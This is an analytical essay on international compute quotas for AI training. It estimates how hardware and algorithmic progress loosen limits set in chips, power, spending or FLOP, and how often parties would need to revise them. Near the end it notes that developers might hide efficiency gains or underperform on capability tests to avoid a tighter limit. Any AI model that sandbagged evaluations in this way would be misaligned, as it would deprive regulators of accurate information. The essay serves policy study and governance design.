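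If a quota covers everyone and is as large as the biggest existing runs, nobody has a stronger model to copy, so the relevant rate is the frontier rate, which is harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown warned that tracking the compute needed to reach an existing capability misses the progress that first made it possible. The same result might have taken an enormous amount of compute with the methods of ten years earlier, but nobody ran that experiment.

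The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues shows more directly what a fixed FLOP limit permits. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, and by about 0.3 after they removed the effect of growing compute. At that rate, developers with fixed compute would need about three and a half years to make an advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The central estimates from the three Llama families are fairly close on this scale, at 0.26 to 0.40 units a year, but range from 4× to 20× when expressed in compute. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to convert a gain in capability into FLOP. The parties cannot avoid that conversion, because they would have to lower the FLOP figure to restore the limit's original effect.

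A quota may need to account for catch-up progress even if everyone obeys it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this progress from 3× to 60× a year and warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. The size above which clusters must be declared would then have to fall along with the limit on training runs.

If a quota binds every frontier developer, 3× to 10× a year is a sensible range of algorithmic progress to plan for. The lower end fits most of the statistical estimates, and the upper end allows for post-training gains, which those estimates largely leave out. If stronger models already exist outside the quota, 10× to 20× a year is a safer range. The true rate could fall outside either range.

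## Whether algorithmic progress would continue at that pace under a cap

The estimates of 3× to 10× a year come from a period when the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. An effective quota would end that growth, and nobody knows from experience how fast algorithms improve without it. Some past gains seem to have been a by-product of larger runs, and such gains would stop if runs stopped growing. Other gains don't require larger runs, but finding new methods still takes experiments, and a cap could leave researchers with too little compute to run them.

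### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues tested whether better algorithms really save as much in small runs as in large ones, by training small language models of two designs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it from 2017 and underlies most of today's language models, relates the tokens in a passage to one another directly. The team trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve of the form

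loss = L₀ + k / C^a,

where C is training compute and L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The exponent a sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. If the two designs had the same exponent, the Transformer would save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Its exponent turned out to be larger, so its advantage widens as runs grow.

Epoch AI puts that advantage at 6.3× for 10^15 FLOP and 26× for 3×10^16 FLOP, so it grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If the trend holds to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000×. The paper's revised text gives slightly different measurements, 7.9× and 29× at two levels of loss, and a smaller extrapolated total.

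The value of one other change also grew with scale. Developers have to divide their compute between a larger model and more training data, and an influential recipe from 2020 put too much into the model. The 2022 correction, called Chinchilla scaling, makes little difference to small runs but more to large ones. The revised paper extrapolates the gains since 2012 to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which it takes as the compute budget of 2023:

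| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20×, less than the 32× that chips would gain in a decade if their performance doubled every two years.

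Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the field had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of its models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the usual methods would show a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. They would have shown no gain if compute had been held fixed.

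The choice of baseline has the same effect. Gundlach's team considers a series of ever-larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. Developers under a new quota would start from today's algorithms, so they could infer little about future progress from the gain over LSTMs.

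*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this dependence as

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, only more compute helps. Under a cap on T, capability would therefore rise to T² and stay there, however many new algorithms researchers found.

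### A long extrapolation from small models

The evidence for scale dependence comes from very small training runs. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer runs reached about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. The figures for 10^23 FLOP are therefore extrapolated by at least five orders of magnitude, and the running example's 3.4×10^25 FLOP is even further outside the measured range. Small errors in the slope make a large difference over that distance. A power law through Epoch AI's two rounded measurements gives about 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP, while a slope 6% steeper gives 20,000×.

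The LSTM's slope is the less certain of the two, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach's team changed the difference between the exponents by up to 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The study also ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 even though training compute grew little. Scale dependence cannot explain that improvement, so it accounts for at most part of algorithmic progress.

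Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the split to study whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate by itself with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. Its pooled rate of 2.5× a year combines four estimates, one of which comes from Gundlach's team. For that estimate, Tadepalli starts from a total gain of 6,930×, about twice the figure in the revised paper, and divides out 2,700× as scale-dependent. The remaining 2.6×, spread over 2012 to 2023, is 9% a year. The other three estimates are between 2.5× and 3.2× a year.

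The 9% figure has a weight of one sixth in the pooled rate, which would rise to about 3.0× without it. That weight may be too low for a world under a cap. If scale-dependent gains end when compute stops growing, the estimate from language-model pre-training is also too high for that world. The choice of weights matters to Tadepalli's conclusion because progress accelerates by itself in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

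### Gains that need no larger runs

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the difference in efficiency. Developers used to train on unfiltered web pages. They now heavily select and rewrite their data, pay experts to produce more, and have AI models generate examples of the tasks they care about. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on this.

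Byrnes reaches a similar view by sorting the gains into five kinds. Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably amounted to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Techniques for handling long texts matter too, but Byrnes cannot put a number on them. Tuning software to each new generation of hardware mostly keeps utilisation from falling and can yield only limited gains. The fourth kind is better data, and the fifth is changes such as training models to reason or to follow human preferences, which add abilities that efficiency measures do not capture well.

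As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this reduction could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from hardware-specific tuning and 8× from better data.

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, so by this split a FLOP limit would have loosened 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. A spending limit would have loosened 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The split is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models. Still, growth in scale cannot have inflated the result, because nanochat's training run was no larger than GPT-2's.

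Some of these gains would last longer than others under a cap. Experts can keep writing training data whatever happens to compute, but distillation requires a better model to learn from. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, including ones trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so developers could distil those. But if nobody may train a stronger model, the gains from distillation will shrink as the small models catch up. Byrnes believes that distillation from ever-better frontier models is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year. If so, a cap on the frontier would weaken that trend too, after a delay.

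Reasoning models add a gain that depends little on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to these models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though they cost more to run. A developer who has reached a FLOP limit can still get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make several attempts at a task and keeping the best.

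Whether a training FLOP limit restricts these methods depends on what it counts:

| Source of gain | Where the compute goes | Does a training FLOP limit count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written or better-filtered data | Very little compute | Hardly anything to count |
| Synthetic data and distillation | Running another model to produce examples | Only if the definition includes data generation |
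| Post-training | More training, and generating attempts for the model to learn from | Yes, unless the definition covers only pre-training |
| Longer reasoning in use | Running the finished model | No |

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers the third row with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. MIRI concedes that the effect of compute spent on post-training or in use is much less well understood than that of pre-training. No training limit covers the last row, but quotas in chips, power or spending do, because owners run their models on the same chips they use for training. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments may have to monitor how people run models if longer reasoning makes them dangerous. Reasoning on that scale might need large clusters, though, which inspectors would already be watching.

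### Whether researchers could still experiment

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Whitfill and colleagues build a model on this, in which algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The parameter β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much running more experiments helps. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of experimental compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

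Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues.

A quota would cause a far more severe slowdown than that. Suppose that algorithms improved 3.5× a year while experimental compute grew 5× a year, in line with the compute of the largest runs. The ratio λ/β is then ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 0.78. Under a quota on the number of chips, experimental compute can still grow as owners replace old chips with faster ones. If it grew 1.3× to 1.7× a year, algorithmic progress would settle at only 1.2× to 1.5× a year.

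A quota in H100-equivalents fixes experimental compute almost completely, so algorithmic progress would slow. With λ equal to 1, algorithms would improve 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.2-fold in the fourth. The total over four years would be about 5×, compared with 150× at the old pace. With λ at 0.5, the four-year total would be about 9×.

A FLOP limit on each training run would have much less effect on research, because it does not restrict the number of experiments.

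The model assumes that only experimental compute limits research. If more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for missing compute, progress would slow less. Tadepalli cites two estimates of how easily labour can replace compute. When the estimate includes all research compute, labour replaces it readily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (above 1, one input can largely stand in for the other). When it includes only experiments at the scale of the largest models, labour cannot replace compute at all. Both estimates come from the same study, so the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

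*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the most direct evidence that researchers can often develop algorithmic innovations under a compute cap. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original papers had used. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute to develop because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Even the Transformer, the most valuable innovation in the MIT study, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the level at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft.

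These figures cover only published work on pre-training, and they leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models. The compute needed also grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant number of operations. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. An owner of 10,000 H100s could still run ten such projects at once, but a cap close to MIRI's would start to interfere with such work.

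Small experiments can also mislead, because a change that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small one. Researchers under a cap might never learn its value. Gundlach's team concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Under a low cap, missing such a change matters less than it seems to, because an innovation that helps only above the cap would not let developers do more within the quota. It would matter to someone who broke the rule, or to everyone once the cap ended.

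The opposing argument is that a cap would change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past innovations may have favoured large runs because compute was growing. When next year's model will be five times as large, a company has little reason to pursue a trick that helps only at today's size. Under a quota, improving efficiency would be almost the only way to get ahead. Barnett expects that researchers would then stop unpromising experiments earlier and shift toward ideas that take little compute to test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that progress would continue even if the world's total compute froze, and points to DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limited hardware.

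DeepSeek shows that a company with scarce compute can catch up. It is weaker evidence than it looks that algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace under a cap, because better-equipped companies kept scaling and some published their methods. A quota that bound everyone would hold back the leaders too, so a slowdown seems more likely in that case, though progress probably wouldn't stop.

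### MIRI's proposal to restrict research

MIRI's draft treaty restricts algorithmic research directly rather than relying on scarce compute to slow it. Scher and colleagues fear that steady progress would eventually make even ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps, which could come without warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress.

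The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into ways to spread a training run across many sites. It also restricts the design and manufacture of better AI chips, which would slow the hardware gains that loosen quotas in chips, power and spending. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted. A division of the treaty's technical body decides which restricted research may go ahead under monitoring and which the parties must prevent. States may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

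Governments have controlled knowledge before. United States law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, and export rules restricted cryptography until 1996. Scher and colleagues think similar controls on AI research are feasible because few people do it at the highest level. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions have basic technical skills.

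*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check compliance. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seem the best means of finding secret projects, while automated code review suits organisations that have declared themselves. The main obstacle is that much research is small in scale. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and Barnett's figures suggest that about half of past innovations needed no more than that. Scale-dependent ideas are easier to catch because they need larger tests. Enforcement would therefore be weakest against ideas that work in small runs, which are also the ones that let developers achieve more under a low FLOP limit.

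The agreement would make secret discoveries less valuable, because inspectors would probably allow monitored clusters to run only algorithms that existed before it. A team that secretly invented a better method could not use it in a declared run of more than 10^22 FLOP, so it would need a large undeclared cluster to use the method at that scale.

Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. If progress were proportional to effort, a rate of 3.5× a year would fall to between 1.01× and 1.13×. The actual rate would probably be somewhat higher, since the first researchers to leave a crowded field were often duplicating other people's work.

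AI systems that can do research would make the ban much harder to enforce. Anyone can copy them, they may run on a few chips, and interviews with researchers would not cover them. Scher notes, though, that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. A government could use the measures aimed at people to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher is also unsure how well states could verify such a ban. *The Closing Window* nevertheless concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

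### Three cases

The evidence does not settle on one rate for a world in which a quota binds every frontier developer, but it narrows the possibilities to three cases:

| Case | Conditions | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | Small experiments, better data and AI researchers make up for the lost growth in compute | 3× to 10× |
| Progress slows | Scale-dependent gains end and other gains go on | 1.2× to 2×, with 1.5× as a central value |
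| Progress stops | States restrict research and enforce the ban | 1× to 1.1× |

The central value of 1.5× falls within the range of four rough figures. Scale-independent gains in the MIT study were 1.1× a year, and Byrnes estimates 1.3× for core algorithms. The nanochat comparison gives 1.7×, and the model by Whitfill and colleagues gives 1.2× to 1.5× under a chip quota. Byrnes relies heavily on the MIT study, so the four figures are not independent, and none properly includes post-training.

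Which case is more likely depends partly on the quota's unit. Limits on chips, power or spending restrict experiments as well as large training runs, so they make a slowdown more likely. A FLOP limit on single runs barely affects research, so it is safer to assume something close to the first case unless the parties also restrict research. If the quota binds only one state or company, the slower cases hardly apply, because that party can keep adopting methods its rivals discover.

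Neither a slowdown nor a stop would take effect at once. Less efficient companies could keep improving by adopting methods that others already use, and developers could still use existing large models to help train new ones. In the first year or two, a quota could therefore loosen faster than the second and third rows of the table suggest, even if research ended the day the quota came into force.

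## How often each unit would need revising

A quota's erosion factor is the yearly hardware gain per unit, h, multiplied by the yearly algorithmic gain, a. Over T years the quota drifts by a factor of (h × a)^T, so if the parties tolerate a drift of k, the revision interval is

T = ln(k) / ln(h × a).

For a quota in training FLOP, h is 1. For the other units, the intervals below use Epoch AI's figures of 1.6 for chips, 1.4 for power and 1.49 for spending, all in the upper part of the plausible range. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a chip quota's erosion factor is 1.6 × 3 = 4.8, and the quota becomes twice as loose in ln(2) / ln(4.8) = 0.44 years, or 5.3 months.

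| Tolerated drift | Algorithmic gain per year | Chips | Power | Spending | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1× (frozen) | 18 months | 25 | 21 | never |
| 2× | 1.5× | 9.5 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| 2× | 3× | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 2× | 10× | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 10× | 1× (frozen) | 59 | 82 | 69 | never |
| 10× | 1.5× | 32 | 37 | 34 | 68 |
| 10× | 3× | 17.6 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 25.2 |
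| 10× | 10× | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |

The algorithmic gains cover three cases: a research ban works (1×), progress slows under the cap (1.5×), or progress continues (3× to 10×). A quota in H100-equivalents would need revising about as often as a FLOP quota, though it also loosens somewhat as memory and connections improve.

Tolerating a tenfold drift instead of a doubling makes every interval 3.3 times as long. To judge which tolerance is reasonable, the parties need to know how much capability the extra compute adds. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, doubling compute adds about 11% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and increasing it tenfold adds about 37%.

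### When the choice of unit matters

Writing the quota in FLOP instead of chips lengthens the time between revisions, and the slower algorithms improve, the more time it adds. It adds less than three weeks if algorithms improve tenfold a year, 2.3 months at threefold a year, and 11 months at 1.5-fold. If algorithms stop improving, a chip quota still needs revising every year and a half, while a FLOP quota never does.

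The formula shows why. Dividing the interval for a FLOP quota by the interval for a quota in another unit gives

ln(h × a) / ln(a) = 1 + ln(h) / ln(a).

The tolerated drift cancels out of the ratio between revision rates. A chip quota needs revising 1.2 times as often as a FLOP quota when a, the yearly gain from algorithms, is 10, 1.4 times as often when a is 3, and 2.2 times as often when a is 1.5. The ratio is exactly 2 when algorithms improve as fast as hardware, and it grows without limit as algorithmic progress approaches zero. A research ban that allowed a little algorithmic progress would still preserve most of the FLOP quota's advantage. At a gain of 1.1× a year, a FLOP quota becomes twice as loose in 7.3 years and a chip quota in 15 months.

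These comparisons assume that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever the unit. They may not, because a chip quota also limits the experiments that researchers can run. If a chip quota slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5× a year and a FLOP limit on single runs left it at 3×, the chip quota would last 9.5 months and the FLOP limit only 7.6. That would reverse the order of the units, even though better chips loosen only the chip quota.

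A quota slows AI development even if nobody revises it. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Algorithms improve threefold a year, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. An unrevised chip quota would reduce that growth to 4.8-fold and an unrevised FLOP quota would reduce it to threefold, before counting any slowdown in research.

### Why chip counts loosen fastest

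A chip's speed can be split up in two ways:

speed per chip = speed per watt × watts per chip

speed per chip = speed per dollar × dollars per chip.

The yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. If each new chip draws more power than the last, speed per chip grows faster than speed per watt, so a chip quota loosens faster than a power quota. If each new chip costs more, a chip quota also loosens faster than a spending quota.

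Both conditions have held for a long time. From the H100 to the B300, speed per watt rose 1.45-fold and rated power rose 1.57-fold, which together give the 2.3-fold gain in speed per chip. Over a longer period, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over those nine years, performance per chip grew by an average of 80% a year, price by 21% and performance per dollar by 49%.

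Part of the chip quota's faster erosion therefore comes from manufacturers putting more silicon into each product and charging more for it, rather than from better technology. The ranking would change if they switched to smaller, cheaper chips, but a chip quota encourages larger, more expensive ones. The figure of 1.6 comes from a market without quotas, so it could prove too low under a chip quota.

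The sources disagree on whether power or spending comes second. The table gives yearly growth factors. The two marked with an asterisk are derived from the identity rather than from a fitted trend.

| Source | Speed per chip | Speed per watt | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's best chip each year | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.37* |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all Nvidia datacenter chips | 1.62 | 1.55* | 1.41 |
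| Epoch AI | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.49 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that performance has improved faster per watt than per dollar, so a power quota would loosen faster than a spending quota. Epoch AI's figures imply the reverse, but the two groups measure different things. Del Sozzo's group uses Nvidia's launch prices since 2007, without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's spending figure starts in 2023, adjusts for inflation and includes Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips. Without the GB300's 4-bit mode, that spending figure would be about 1.40, the same as the figure for power.

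The disagreement makes little practical difference while algorithms improve quickly. If they improve 3× a year, Del Sozzo's rates for the best chips mean revising a power quota every 5.4 months and a spending quota every 5.9 months, while Epoch AI's rates give 5.8 and 5.6 months. The gap is wider if algorithms don't improve at all. Del Sozzo's rates then give 19 months for power and 26 for spending, while Epoch AI's give 25 and 21.

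Drafters comparing units should take all the rates from the same chips and years. Combining the recent 1.3× growth in speed per chip with the longer-run 1.4× growth in speed per watt would imply that power quotas loosen faster than chip quotas, which could be true only if chips were drawing less power each year.

### The running example after two years

Suppose the parties set the running example's quota today and leave it unchanged for two years, while algorithms improve threefold a year. The second column below shows the effective compute of a 100-day run after those two years, compared with 3.4×10^25 FLOP at the start. The other columns show how far the parties would have to cut the quota to restore its original effect, at three rates of algorithmic progress.

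| Original quota | Effective compute after two years, at 3× | New quota at 1.5× | New quota at 3× | New quota at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 7.8×10^26 FLOP | 1,740 chips | 430 chips | 39 chips |
| 15 MW | 6.0×10^26 FLOP | 3.4 MW | 0.85 MW | 0.08 MW |
| $260 million | 6.8×10^26 FLOP | $52 million | $13 million | $1.2 million |
| 3.4×10^25 FLOP | 3.1×10^26 FLOP | 1.5×10^25 FLOP | 3.8×10^24 FLOP | 3.4×10^23 FLOP |

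At 3× a year, two years of progress would require the parties to cut a chip quota by 96% and a FLOP quota by 89%. A lower FLOP limit applies to future training runs, and owners can keep using their chips for smaller runs or for running existing models. But a lower chip or power limit forces owners to switch off or give up working hardware.

A cut in a chip quota also affects owners of old hardware most. The figure of 430 assumes the owner has the newest chips. An owner who still had the original 10,000 H100s would have gained only from better algorithms, and a cut to about 1,100 chips would be enough to offset that gain. With only 430 of them, that owner would have less than half the intended computing power and would need to buy new chips to catch up.

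### Starting lower to delay the first revision

The parties can postpone revisions by setting the quota well below the level that worries them. If they set it at a tenth of that level, the rows for a tenfold drift show how long it takes to reach it. For a FLOP limit, this is about two years if the drift is 3× a year and one year if it is 10×.

Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about 10× for future improvements in post-training. If post-training alone is equivalent to tripling training compute every year, as Anthropic has informally estimated, that buffer would last 25 months. Heim and Koessler doubt that post-training can raise a model's abilities to those of models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If they are right, the buffer would last longer.

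MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, which leaves a second buffer between the two thresholds. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with 10^22 FLOP innocuous so far, but warn that this could change if research continues despite the treaty. If training methods became 3× more efficient each year, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would match a run of 10^24 FLOP with today's methods after 4.2 years. This would take two years at 10× a year, and 48 years at 1.1×, which a mostly effective research ban might allow. The monitoring threshold could therefore stay in place for decades or need lowering within a few years, depending on how well the research ban works.

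### How uncertain the intervals are

Anson Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress is 2× to 50× a year. At those rates, a FLOP quota would become twice as loose in between 12 months and about two, and a chip quota in between 7.2 months and 1.9. A FLOP quota lasts longer at every rate, but how long it lasts is harder to predict because it depends entirely on algorithmic progress, which is less certain than hardware progress. A chip quota also loosens as hardware improves, and that steadier gain narrows the range.

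The difference is greater if the parties do not know how a cap will affect research. If algorithmic gains could be anywhere from 1.1× to 10× a year, a FLOP quota could need revising after anything from less than four months to more than seven years, and a chip quota after three to 15 months. A government that chose FLOP to avoid frequent revisions would be relying on algorithmic gains being slow, which it can't confirm until the quota is in force.

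Uncertainty about hardware matters much less while algorithms are improving. If algorithms improve 3× a year, assuming a yearly hardware gain of 1.3× instead of 1.7× lengthens the revision interval for a chip quota from 5.1 months to 6.1. With frozen algorithms, the interval would double from 16 months to 32. The pattern is similar for a spending quota. Across Epoch AI's confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar, 36% to 66% a year, the revision interval is 5.2 to 5.9 months if algorithms improve 3× a year and 16 to 27 months if they are frozen.

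The formula also spreads hardware progress evenly over the year, but chips arrive in generations. Parties who reviewed a chip quota every five months would often find no hardware gain and then a large one. The rate of progress can also change during an agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's recent improvement on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

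### Revising too late or too early

If the parties revise a quota too late, developers will already have trained models that the original limit was meant to prevent, and tightening the limit will not remove them. Scher and colleagues accept that once developers openly release a model's parameters, governments cannot feasibly stop people from using it.

A premature cut is easier to reverse, since the parties can raise the limit again and developers can do the training then. Until they do, the public goes without useful AI and owners' expensive chips sit idle. Repeated cuts against dangers that never appear could also lead some parties to leave the agreement, which might loosen the limit more than a late revision would. Heim and Koessler expect a threshold set as a precaution to rise as regulators learn which models are risky, so some early cuts would probably turn out to have been unnecessary.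 As with the original limit, the case for erring on the strict side depends on how dangerous the next increase in capability is.

Revisions also take time and negotiation, so the parties should not aim for the smallest possible drift. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let R be the cost of one revision, let g = ln(h × a) be the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute, and let c be the yearly cost of each unit of that logarithmic drift. With a revision every T years, the average drift is gT/2, and the total cost per year is

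R/T + c × g × T/2.

The best interval between revisions is T = √(2R / (c × g)), so if g quadruples, the interval halves. For example, suppose that when algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, it is best to revise a FLOP quota each time it has loosened twofold, which is every 20.5 months. If algorithms instead improved tenfold a year, the best interval would be 8.6 months, by which time the quota would have loosened about fivefold. The parties should then revise more often but also accept more drift between revisions. The formula assumes that harm rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. If a model becomes dangerous abruptly at some level of capability, the parties need to keep the quota below that level, however burdensome the revisions are.

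### Reviews on fixed dates

Most proposals leave revision to periodic reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of treaty proposals, reports that compute thresholds are expected to be revised periodically as better algorithms reduce the compute a given model needs. Sastry and colleagues also list periodic review among their safeguards for compute controls. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose convening an expert panel regularly and giving regulators the power to change limits quickly.

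A panel can weigh evidence that no formula includes, such as new defences against misuse, but the quota keeps loosening while it deliberates. If a panel reviews a FLOP limit once a year, each change takes six months to come into force, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit will have loosened by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, when the first change applies after 1.5 years. Drafters who use the interval formula to set the review date therefore need to subtract the time a change takes.

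They can also set the starting level to allow for the drift. A quota that starts at its intended level and becomes twice as loose before each revision is too loose almost all the time. If it starts at 71% of the intended level, it ends each period at 141%, so it is too strict for the first half of the period and too loose for the second.

### Automatic reductions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in 2023 for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI system. He wanted the ceiling to fall over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms, but did not say how fast.

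To keep pace with a threefold algorithmic gain, the parties would have to divide a FLOP limit by 3 each year and a chip quota by 4.8. One large yearly cut would encourage developers to rush through their biggest runs just before it. Monthly cuts of 8.7% for FLOP or 12.3% for chips would produce the same yearly reductions and give developers less reason to rush. For a FLOP limit, the parties would also have to decide whether a run already under way could finish under the limit in force when it began.

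An automatic rule could instead follow an observed quantity. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold tied to the model trained with the most compute, or set an order of magnitude below it. This suits a reporting threshold, which can rise with the frontier so that it keeps covering only the leading models, but it does not suit a quota. A quota tied to the largest model ever trained would never fall. A quota set at a tenth of the largest recent run would fall about tenfold at every update, because the previous quota would have capped the recent runs.

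A fixed yearly cut avoids that problem, but any error in the assumed rate compounds. The table shows how much effective compute a FLOP limit would allow after two years, with 1 as the original level.

| True algorithmic gain per year | No revision | Limit divided by 1.5 each year | Limit divided by 3 each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 1.5× | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3× | 9 | 4 | 1.0 |
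| 10× | 100 | 44 | 11 |

Dividing the limit by 3 each year is much better than never revising it if progress continues at 3× or 10× a year. If a cap and research restrictions slow progress to 1.1× a year, then after two years the same schedule makes the limit more than seven times as strict as intended. Dividing by 1.5 keeps the error within about a factor of two in the slower cases, but leaves the limit very loose if progress is fast.

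### Revisions triggered by measured progress

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest changing the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than the previous best. They consider such tests useful for adjusting a compute limit, but don't think they should directly decide when AI development must pause, because they cannot reveal every danger. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

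If the authority tolerated a twofold drift, it would lower a FLOP limit once the least compute needed to reach a reference score had halved. For quotas on chips, power or spending, it would also need to adjust for changes in hardware, which it could work out from data sheets and prices. This rule would need no forecast, and the limit would stay the same if progress stopped.

But these measurements are noisy, as the spread of Scher's estimates shows, and the choice of test also matters. Epoch AI used four measures to examine whether AI capabilities had accelerated. Three fitted a pattern in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Several other curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. An authority that relied on one test could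 cut the limit sharply because of a change that another test did not detect.

A trigger would also give developers a reason to hide their progress. A company that reported a more efficient model would lower its own limit, so it might keep the model secret or underperform on the tests. The authority would therefore need its own source of data. Under MIRI's draft, it would get this data by monitoring mid-sized runs and evaluating the resulting models. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the treaty body at least somewhat informed about algorithmic progress despite the bans. This monitoring would miss improvements that developers tested only in smaller runs.

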